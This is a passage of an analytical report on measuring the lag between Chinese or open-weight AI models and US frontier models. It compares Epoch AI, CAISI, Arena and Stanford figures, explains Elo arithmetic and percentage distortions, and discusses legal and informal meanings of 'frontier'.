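Most of the difference between 4 and 7 months comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI drew many random resamples of the benchmark results, refitted the index on each, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. A model that is probably a little worse can pass this test. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose from 4 months to 6. Dividing the gap in points by the rate of progress makes no such allowance, so its result should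 be compared with the 6-month figure.

The remaining month is within the margin of error, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which converts to 6 to 9.4 months. The two measures also respond differently to a new US record, which immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the lag measured by release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out one day after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and was 12.5 points below it in the September data, which converts to 10.7 months. If V4 Pro had come out two days earlier, the leader would have been GPT-5.4 Pro and the gap would have been 9.3 points, or 8 months. By release dates, the lag would have been 8.5 months in either case, because V4 Pro was within a point of GPT-5, which was that old. CAISI's estimate of "about 8 months" for V4 Pro, which used other tests, is close to the 8.5 months.

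The 5 percent rule makes poorly tested models seem less far behind. The less evidence there is about a model, the more its score varies between resamples, and the easier it is for that model to win 5 percent of the time. The rule's result is best read as the smallest lag that the data can't rule out, and the 6 months as a best guess.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, and at that speed an 8-point gap would be a lag of 16 months. When the leaders speed up, the lag in months shrinks even if the gap in points stays the same.

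Epoch AI's two analyses also seem to disagree about the years before 2026. The earlier one found that open-weight models lagged by an average of 3 months from January 2023 to October 2025. The other found an average lag of 7 months for Chinese models over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. One likely reason is that the open-weight group included American models. In July 2024 the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1, which scored 129, while the best Chinese model scored about 125.

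### Kimi K3, measured seven ways

The table lists the lags scaling01 calculated just after Kimi K3 came out. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of benchmarks, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Lag in months | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 | (starting point) |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 | Curves through each country's leading models replace K3's own score |
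| ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 | Different index, and K3's own score again |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 | Trend lines again |
| ECI, forward-looking, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 | New direction, with Claude Mythos Preview as the target |
| ECI, forward-looking, trend of Z.ai (another Chinese lab) | 8.8 | Different developer |
| ECI, forward-looking, trend of all leading Chinese models | 11 | All Chinese developers together |

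The neighbouring-models method compares K3 with the US models just below and just above it. On the Artificial Analysis index, these are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days (1.6 months) before K3, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days (1.2 months) before. The true lag should lie between these two figures, since the frontier passed K3's level at some point between the two releases.

The trend-line method fits one curve to the leading US models and another to the leading Chinese models, then measures the horizontal distance between them. This nearly doubled the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, because K3 was well above the Chinese curve. Scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing, but acknowledges that they hide a real change of pace. If K3 marked the start of faster Chinese progress, which only later releases could show,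 the trend line understated that progress.

Switching to the ECI added about three months to both kinds of estimate. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, on which K3 did well, whereas the ECI uses the data to estimate how informative each benchmark is.

On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), then 161 and 133 days old. Using a provisional score of 155.53, Scaling01 estimated that K3 was most likely 5.27 months behind. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, K3 scored 157.33, still between the same two models, so the range stayed at 4.4 to 5.3 months but the most likely value fell to about 4.9. Converting points to time gives nearly the same answer, since K3 was 5.15 points below Fable 5, or 4.4 months at 14 points a year.

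The last three rows are about when Chinese models will reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 for selected organisations only. Whether a model with such a limited release belongs to the frontier depends on the definition. Mythos Preview had no ECI score, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a 90 percent interval of 158 to 166. The third-party reference page *Epoch AI* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, because Anthropic's index draws mostly on internal benchmarks.

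That uncertainty is as large as the differences between the rows. Moonshot's trend rises by 13.8 points a year, so it would need another 4.3 months if the true score were 166 instead of 161, or 2.6 fewer if it were 158. The 8.6-month estimate could therefore be anything from 6 to 13 months, even assuming the trend itself is right.

Scaling01 also counts the forward-looking lag from the Mythos launch on 7 April 2026. On the trend of all the leading Chinese models, they reach 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after that launch. By the formula at the start of this section, the count should start on the day of the analysis. Counted from the day K3 came out, the wait is 7.7 months on that trend, and 5.3 months instead of 8.6 on Moonshot's own trend. The 11-month figure is a prediction about the other lag, that on 7 March 2027 Chinese models will match a US model that is 11 months old.

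### Release dates and completion dates

All of these lags are measured between release dates, but developers have their models before release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before its launch, although scaling01 could not tell whether that was the same version as the one launched. Counting from February would lengthen the 11-month lag to 12.4 months.

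The correction has to cover both sides. If the US lab holds its model back for *h* days after finishing it, and the Chinese lab holds its model back for *k* days, then:

lag between completion dates = lag between release dates + *h* − *k*

If both labs wait six weeks to release a finished model, the lag between completion dates equals the lag between release dates. If the US lab waits six weeks and the Chinese lab two, the lag between completion dates is four weeks longer than the lag between release dates. Scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the US could add about a month. The waits at Chinese labs are mostly unknown, so nobody can apply the formula properly yet.

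Sometimes a lab announces a model well before releasing it, which adds a third date. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI's data list both dates, and its account of the Chinese lag uses the April one. Using the December date would add almost four months to the lag of any Chinese model measured from o3.

The right date depends on who is asking. A company that wants to buy access cares about the release date, since it could not have used the model before then. An official who wants to know how far ahead US research is should care about when the model was completed. A lab that uses its own models to help build the next ones benefits as soon as the model works.

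### The figures in late 2026

Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on the ECI on 1 September 2026. Its lag had grown as time passed, from 4.4–5.3 months at release to 5.9–6.8 months.

The frontier has kept moving since. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the ECI with 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two points are worth 1.7 months at the usual speed, so a revision of that size can matter as much as a new release. Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied in September. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

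These scores are close to the trend Epoch AI fitted to models up to June, which gives 167 for late October. The rate of 14 points a year is therefore still reasonable for converting points into months.

Epoch AI's newest estimate for open-weight models covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. Scaling01's forecasts can soon be tested, since Moonshot's trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score on 23 December 2026.

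## How the choice of tests and units changes the gap

Every estimate of a lag in months is based on a list of test scores, and two evaluators can choose very different lists. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro on 22 benchmarks in the main table of its report and CAISI tested it on nine, with only two in common. The choice of tests accounts for most of the difference between the estimates of "3 to 6 months" and "about 8". The unit matters too, since a writer can describe the same lead on a popular ranking as 39 points, 2.7 percent, 56 votes in 100 or about five months.

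### DeepSeek V4 Pro: one report, three readings

*DeepSeek-V4* bases its estimate of the lag on standard reasoning benchmarks. V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2, then about four months old, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, then about five months old, but fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. These results imply a lag of two to five months, slightly shorter than DeepSeek's estimated range.

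Others read the same report differently. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought DeepSeek was conceding that V4 was comparable to models "released roughly half a year ago". CAISI wrote that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI's reading is generous to DeepSeek. Counting wins and losses in DeepSeek's main table gives this:

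| US model | Benchmarks with both scores | V4 Pro higher | Equal | V4 Pro lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 11 | 1 | 9 |

V4 Pro was roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost to the other two models more often than it won, although some losses were tiny (73.6 against 73.8 on one test of tool use). CAISI contrasted a gap of 2 months with one of 8, but the two organisations' actual conclusions were closer, at 3 to 6 months and about 8 months.

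CAISI's nine tests produced the scores below. GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro, too late for DeepSeek's table.

| Test | Content | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
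| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points on the top three tests and 4 on the other six. Against Opus 4.6, it is 16 points behind on the top three and less than a point ahead on the other six. CAISI's results can therefore support different estimates of the gap, depending on which tests are counted. Someone who saw only the lower six rows would put V4 Pro level with a US model from February 2026. Using all nine tests, CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, from August 2025.

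### How CAISI gets from scores to months

CAISI's method has four steps.

1. Run the models on the tasks, with the same agent software and the same limits on how much text a model may process.
2. Fit a simple form of item response theory (IRT), the model behind Epoch AI's index. CAISI's version works on single tasks and has no slope, so it treats every task as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones.
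3. In the fit, give equal weight to each of five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within a domain, to each benchmark.
4. Measure the distance in time between trend lines through each country's leading models. The US line runs roughly 8 months ahead.

The weighting in the third step affects the gap a good deal. The hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their domain, so each gets a fifth of the weight among these nine tests, and PortBench gets a tenth. These three tests, on which V4 Pro does worst, carry half the weight. V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 in a plain average of the nine tests and 7.7 points behind in an average with CAISI's weights. CAISI does not average scores this way, but its weights shift the fitted capability in the same direction.

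Weighting each domain equally is no more correct than weighting each test equally. An official worried about hacking might want cybersecurity to count for more than a fifth of the total, while a school choosing a maths tutor would hardly care about it.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI. When NIST announced CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". An evaluator with that sponsor could choose tests that make Chinese models look weak.

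CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. This rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking, but the suite could still have favored skills in which US labs are strong. One of CAISI's charts is selective, because its second panel shows only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags. The rating and the lag estimate do not have this problem, since they also include the benchmarks on which V4 Pro does well.

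An evaluator can also make an open-weight model look weak by running it badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond (90 percent, against 90.1 in DeepSeek's report). On SWE-Bench Verified, however, DeepSeek reported a near tie, with 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI found a five-point gap, with 74 percent for V4 Pro and 79 for Opus 4.6.

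CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests that the likely causes are its instructions to the model, its agent software and its limit on tokens (short chunks of text). Those conditions lowered V4 Pro's score by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by about 2. DeepSeek used its own agent software, which may have suited its model better. It is hard to say which set-up is fairer, because a customer would use neither.

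Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, but models are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI treats this as a strength of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench, which are held-out benchmarks, meaning that their tasks are not public. The large gaps on both tests suggest that V4 Pro's scores on public tests partly reflect familiarity with the tasks. But outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI had not yet released a detailed description of the test when it published the lag.

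The evidence for familiarity is also weaker than it looks. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 44 percent on PortBench, which is held-out. GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model that CAISI also tested, scored 73 and 41. If the drop shows that V4 Pro trained on the public test, it shows the same about GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by the most, 39 points, on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's cybersecurity platform and does not list as held-out.

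Differences in difficulty could explain these scores about as well as whether the tests are public or secret. The three mathematics tests are so easy for current models that all four models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90 percent, which leaves little room for a gap. The hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are hard enough to separate the models. To tell the two explanations apart, CAISI would need pairs of equally hard tests, with one public and one secret test in each pair.

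The best reason to believe the 8 months comes from outside the government, since Epoch AI's index gives a lag of 8.5 months.

### Kimi K3: first in web design, well behind in cybersecurity

V4 Pro's uneven scores are not unusual. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was first in the world on one ranking and far behind the leader on another in the same week.

The ranking K3 led comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. K3 scored 1,679 points for front-end code (the part of a website that users see), ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that K3 tied with Sol and beat the standard version of Claude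 Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking.

A week later the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main comparisons were these:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 (previous best open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
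| Complete runs of that attack | not stated | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |
| Score on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 tasks | 24% | 32% | higher, shown only in a chart |
| ExploitBench tasks taken to the most severe stage | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The two institutes switched off the US models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. The scores therefore reflect what the models can do, which for the US models is more than the public versions will do for most customers. The institutes also warn that K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it depends on ExploitBench alone. That uncertainty could matter for K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2, but it hardly affects the comparison with US models, where the gap is large and the simulated attack shows a gap in the same direction.

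Moonshot's own choice of tests would not have shown how much K3's lag varied by subject. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested cybersecurity, chemistry, biology or very long inputs. Moonshot also left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which early results put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was already seven months old. So on the day after its release, K3 lagged by more than seven months in hard mathematics and not at all in front-end code.

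*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, on GDPval-AA v2, a head-to-head test of office work. Even "coding" is too broad a label, because K3's position varies between coding tests. Scaling01 found it level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Kotlin (2026), the programming language project, placed K3 ninth in its ranking of coding agents, updated on 20 November. K3 solved 66.7 percent of tasks, against 75.3 percent for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Part of that gap is due to K3's age, because the US models above it came out later. The agent software also differs from entry to entry, so each score measures a model and its software together.

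In July, a company that builds websites could reasonably have treated K3 as a frontier model, but a security agency could not. An overall lag for K3 has to combine its web development and security skills, and whoever computes it decides how much each skill counts by choosing the tests and weights.

### What a rating point means

Arena's scores and CAISI's are both Elo-type ratings. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the original system to rank chess players from their results. In it, the chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

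chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Arena uses people's votes in place of chess games. Each vote counts as a win for one model, and the ratings are the numbers that best fit all the votes. A 400-point lead means the higher-rated model has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote, and smaller leads mean much less than newcomers tend to expect.

| Rating lead | Chance of winning | Odds of winning |
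|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 39 | 56% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

K3 ranked first in front-end code with a 48-point lead over Fable 5, which means that developers preferred K3's page only about 57 times in 100.

CAISI's scale rates a model against tasks instead of other models, so a task's difficulty replaces the opponent's rating and solving the task counts as a win. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800, a difference of 460 points. In the joint assessment of K3, every 400 points is a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so 460 points means 10^(460/400), or about 14 times the odds. (CAISI's V4 page rounds 200 points to a threefold increase, which would give 12.5.) Each rating has a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the difference is 460 plus or minus 40, and the odds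 ratio is between about 11 and 18.

Fourteen times the odds does not mean fourteen times as many tasks. Here is what it means for single tasks of different difficulty:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 21% | 79% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

The table also shows why scores on whole benchmarks look closer than a factor of 14 would suggest. On the hacking test, where V4 Pro was furthest behind, the scores of 32 and 71 percent give an odds ratio of only about 5. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks from the first, second and last rows. V4 Pro would score about 40 percent and GPT-5.5 about 64 percent, an odds ratio of 2.6, even though the ratio on each task is 14. The overall ratio is lower because the benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that both usually fail.

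As on Epoch AI's index, only differences between ratings are meaningful. Taking a percentage of a rating makes no sense, just as 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C.

### Stanford's 2.7 percent

One of the year's best-known claims about the US and China is based on a percentage of Arena ratings. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". The figure behind the claim was a US lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Arena and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

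If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the models would be rated 2,503 and 2,464, and the gap would be 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.4 percent. If it subtracted 1,425, the ratings would be 78 and 39, and the gap would be 100 percent. In each case, voters would prefer the US model about 56 times in 100.

Leads of about the same number of points can also be different percentages on two real scales. DeepSeek estimated V4 Pro's rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces at 3,206 and GPT-5.4's at 3,168. That 38-point lead is almost the same as Opus 4.6's lead on Arena, but it is 1.2% instead of 2.7%, only because Codeforces ratings are higher.

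Percentages also distort comparisons over time. A lead of 100 points is 10 percent when the trailing model has 1,000 points and 6.7 percent when it has 1,500. The leading ratings on Arena have climbed for years, so the percentage shrinks a little even if voters' preferences do not change. Stanford HAI describes the lead of closed over open-weight models as 15.2 percent in May 2023, 0.5 percent in August 2024 and 3.4 percent in March 2026. With these leads, the closed model would win about 73, 51 and 57 of every 100 votes. The lead shrinks and then grows in both units, so the percentages mislead mainly about size. Stanford's text gives the last figure as both 3.3 and 3.4 percent, probably because 49 points is 3.3 percent of the leader's rating and 3.4 percent of the follower's.

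Stanford's verdict could still be right if 56 votes in 100 is close enough to a tie, as it may be for someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions. But the same ratings can also be converted into a time lag. The best US model's rating rose from 1,405 points in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. At that rate, 39 points is worth a little over five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two dates, but it is close to the lags that other methods give, and five months is hard to describe as a closed gap.

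Arena also makes differences between models look smaller. Its users mostly ask what they like, and when both models can answer well, the vote depends on style or chance. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 199 points, which means its odds of solving a task were about three times as high. The 39 and 199 figures do not contradict each other, because the two comparisons use different Chinese models and define a win differently.

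Stanford HAI has doubts about Arena, citing a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues arguing that developers can test several variants of a model without listing them in the public ranking, and that extra data from Arena helps a model do better on it. A high ranking may therefore partly reflect adaptation to Arena.

The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had collapsed to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but these figures use different units. The older figures are differences in the share of test questions that models answered correctly, and the new one is a percentage of an Arena rating, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap shrank.

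### The 6 percent and 3 percent in the press

In July, The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported an estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company Bloomberg, that Chinese models had trailed US models by 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. The article mentions that two Chinese models had made the global ranking of LiveBench, which scores models on a mixture of questions and puzzles, but it doesn't give the scores or the calculation behind the 6 percent, so readers cannot check that figure from the article.

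The October figure of 3 percent is easier to check. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the Bloomberg story, gives the two LiveBench scores, 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference is 2.3 points, which would round to 2, but it is 2.8 percent of either score, so the published 3 percent must be a relative gap. The June figure was probably calculated the same way, since Bloomberg Intelligence presents the numbers as one series.

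Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a real zero, so it makes sense to divide one model's score by another's. The resulting percentage can still make the gap look small when scores are high. Suppose a Chinese model's odds of solving a task are always half those of the best US model. When the US model scores 60 percent, the Chinese model scores 43 percent and is 29 percent behind. When the US model scores 97 percent, the Chinese model scores 94 percent and is only 3 percent behind, though its odds are still half as high.

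This did not produce most of the fall from 15 percent early in 2026 to 3 percent in the autumn. With the top score at 83.4, a model with half the leader's odds would score about 72 and trail by 14 percent. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, which puts its odds at about 85 percent of the leader's, so the narrowing on LiveBench was real. These scores don't show how far it extends beyond LiveBench, and Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, cautioned that such rankings change.

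The same gap looks larger when errors are counted instead of correct answers. If the scores are read as shares of tasks solved, V4.1 Flash failed 18.9 percent and the leader 16.6 percent, so the Chinese model made about 14 percent more mistakes. The effect is stronger on GPQA-Diamond in CAISI's tests, where V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. V4 Pro was 6 percentage points behind, or about 6 percent in relative terms, but it made two and a half times as many errors. A company that has to check and correct every mistake would care most about the ratio of errors.

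China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the October figure as "around 3 percent" without naming LiveBench. The same article cited Stanford's 2.7 percent and an estimate by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University that the gap had narrowed to "about two to three months". Stanford's figure is a share of an Arena rating in March and the other percentage is a share of a LiveBench score in September, so they don't independently confirm each other. Neither translates into Zhang's two to three months. At the pace the top Arena ratings were rising, Stanford's 2.7 percent was equivalent to about five months.

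## What "frontier" and "near-frontier" refer to

All of these percentages measure how far a trailing model is from a leading one, and writers often call the leading position "the frontier". That can mean the best model the public can use, the best in any lab, the best from one country or the best that anyone can download. Lawmakers also use the word for a class of models that need not be among the best. "Near-frontier" is ambiguous in the same way, and it is also vague because there is no set distance that counts as near.

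### Five meanings of "frontier"

| Meaning | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Released frontier | The highest-scoring model on a named test that the public can use on a given date | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the ECI in November 2026 |
| Lab frontier | The most capable model that any developer has trained by that date, released or not | Possibly OpenAI's Astra in early August 2026, weeks before its release |
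| National frontier | The highest-scoring released model by a developer from one country | Kimi K3 for China, on the ECI of 1 September 2026 |
| Open-weight frontier | The highest-scoring model whose trained parameters anyone can download | Kimi K3, once its parameters were available |
| Legal class | Every model whose training took more than a fixed amount of computing | In California, any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations |

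A single model can be on one frontier but not another. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its parameters only on 27 July, according to Axios. During those 11 days K3 was the best Chinese model, but nobody could download it, so it was not yet on the open-weight frontier.

A frontier based on several tests also doesn't show which model is best on each one. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, improved on the previous open-weight frontier in November 2025. It beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's older open-weight model, on seven of CAISI's eight tests. On the eighth, a hacking test called Cybench, it solved 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 49.5 percent for gpt-oss.

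### The legal class

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations," according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An operation is a single step of arithmetic. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model first trained with 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it.

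A "large frontier developer" is also defined by revenue: together with its affiliates, it must have had more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue could train the best model in the world without publishing one. It would still have to publish a transparency report with the model and report serious incidents.

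The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a lower threshold. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this term to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations qualifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with such laws, states that it depends on legal computing thresholds, unlike the company's own safety policy.

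A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply but can pick out the wrong models. Suppose two labs train equally good models, one using 2 × 10^25 operations and the other, less efficiently, using 2 × 10^26. Both exceed the EU's threshold, but only the second is a "frontier model" under California law. Unless the law changes, it will still be one in 2035, however far it has fallen behind newer models.

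By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The law doesn't define "frontier" here, so officials will have to check the exact number in the definition against the word's everyday meaning.

Outsiders also currently have difficulty verifying that a model is frontier or near-frontier. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, model size and cost are among the details that outside reviewers may not disclose.

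### Hard cases for "near-frontier" and its relatives

"State of the art" is the easiest of these phrases to make exact. When a claim names a test and a date, the phrase means that nobody had reported a better result on that test by that date. For example, Kimi K3 was state of the art in front-end code on Arena in July 2026. Without a test, the phrase may not be about capability. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes this to mean that they must meet and exceed best practice, which a company with a mediocre model could do.

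"Frontier-level" suggests equality with the leaders. Axios used the term in its headline about K3, but the story was more careful, saying that K3 "may rival the best American systems" and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. K3 was first in web design and far behind in mathematics, so whether it was "near-frontier" in July depends on the speaker's criterion.

- If a model has to match the leader on one important task, K3 was not just near the frontier but on it.
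- If it has to be within 5 ECI points of the leader, K3 narrowly missed, since it was 5.15 points below Claude Fable 5. With a limit of 6 points it qualifies.
- If it has to be less than six months behind on every important skill, K3 failed, because a seven-month-old model beat it on very hard mathematics problems.

The one-task rule is good enough for a web-design firm. The every-skill rule is better for a company that wants one model for all of its staff, since most complaints will be about the model's weakest skill. Naming a skill makes the term clearer, but even "frontier-level mathematics" can be ambiguous. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5 on one set of competition problems (93.1 percent against 91.8) and lower on another (84.3 against 91.9).

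"Frontier" is also ambiguous when applied to a model that led until recently. When K3 came out, Axios described Claude Opus 4.8 as a model that "sat at the frontier of AI just weeks ago". By then Fable 5 had overtaken it. Opus 4.8 was no longer at the frontier if the term means the single best model, but it probably still was if the term means a group of models close to the best. A two-year contract that promises "a frontier model" should therefore specify whether the supplier has to replace the model when a better one appears.

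Models with the same score can differ in what they achieve for the same money. Suppose two models each have a 10 percent chance of finding a particular security flaw per attempt, but an attempt costs $1 with one and $10 with the other. For $10, the cheaper model gets ten attempts and, if the attempts are independent, a 65 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once. The more expensive model gets one attempt and a 10 percent chance. A benchmark that allows one attempt per task would rank them equal, and a headline claiming that the more expensive model had matched the leader could be true.

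Whether the difference matters depends on the user. A software company that checks thousands of programs would notice it immediately, while an intelligence agency after a single valuable flaw could pay more. Anthropic's policy sets a limit for a similar problem. One of its thresholds is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at "competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of 5.

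### Models that labs have not released

In July 2026 the US adviser David Sacks argued that the US lead is larger if one also counts what is "in the lab". As with completion dates, the same adjustment has to be made for both countries. Suppose the best released US model leads the best released Chinese model by 5 ECI points, and US labs have an unreleased model that scores 8 points higher than their released one. Counting unreleased models, the US lead is 10 points if the best Chinese unreleased model is 3 points ahead of the released one, but only 3 points if it is 10 points ahead.

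There is good evidence for the American half of the argument. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which it had not yet released. "Critical" is the top level in its safety policy. In cybersecurity it means, for instance, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. In the 25 days between the two posts, the public knew that OpenAI probably had a much better hacking model than any it was selling. But the August announcement gave no test scores, so nobody could express the difference in points or months.

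The Chinese half is mostly guesswork, because little is known about how long Chinese labs hold back finished models. Sacks may well be right, but outsiders cannot check his claim as they can a claim about released models.

Outsiders have partial sources on unreleased American models. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, which must cover an internal model if the company decides that it poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of such a decision. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so state officials may know things about the lab frontier that researchers and journalists do not.

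None of this gives the public a capability score. Outsiders, except any assessors the labs let in, cannot find out when a lab finished a model, how good it is, or sometimes whether it exists.

One number that might help is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post from 30 November, OpenAI has decided to publish how its perplexity scores have changed over time and wants perplexity to become part of a common measure of progress. Two labs' scores are comparable only if both use the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way, and outsiders cannot confirm the score of a model they cannot run.

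### Safety policies that depend on rivals

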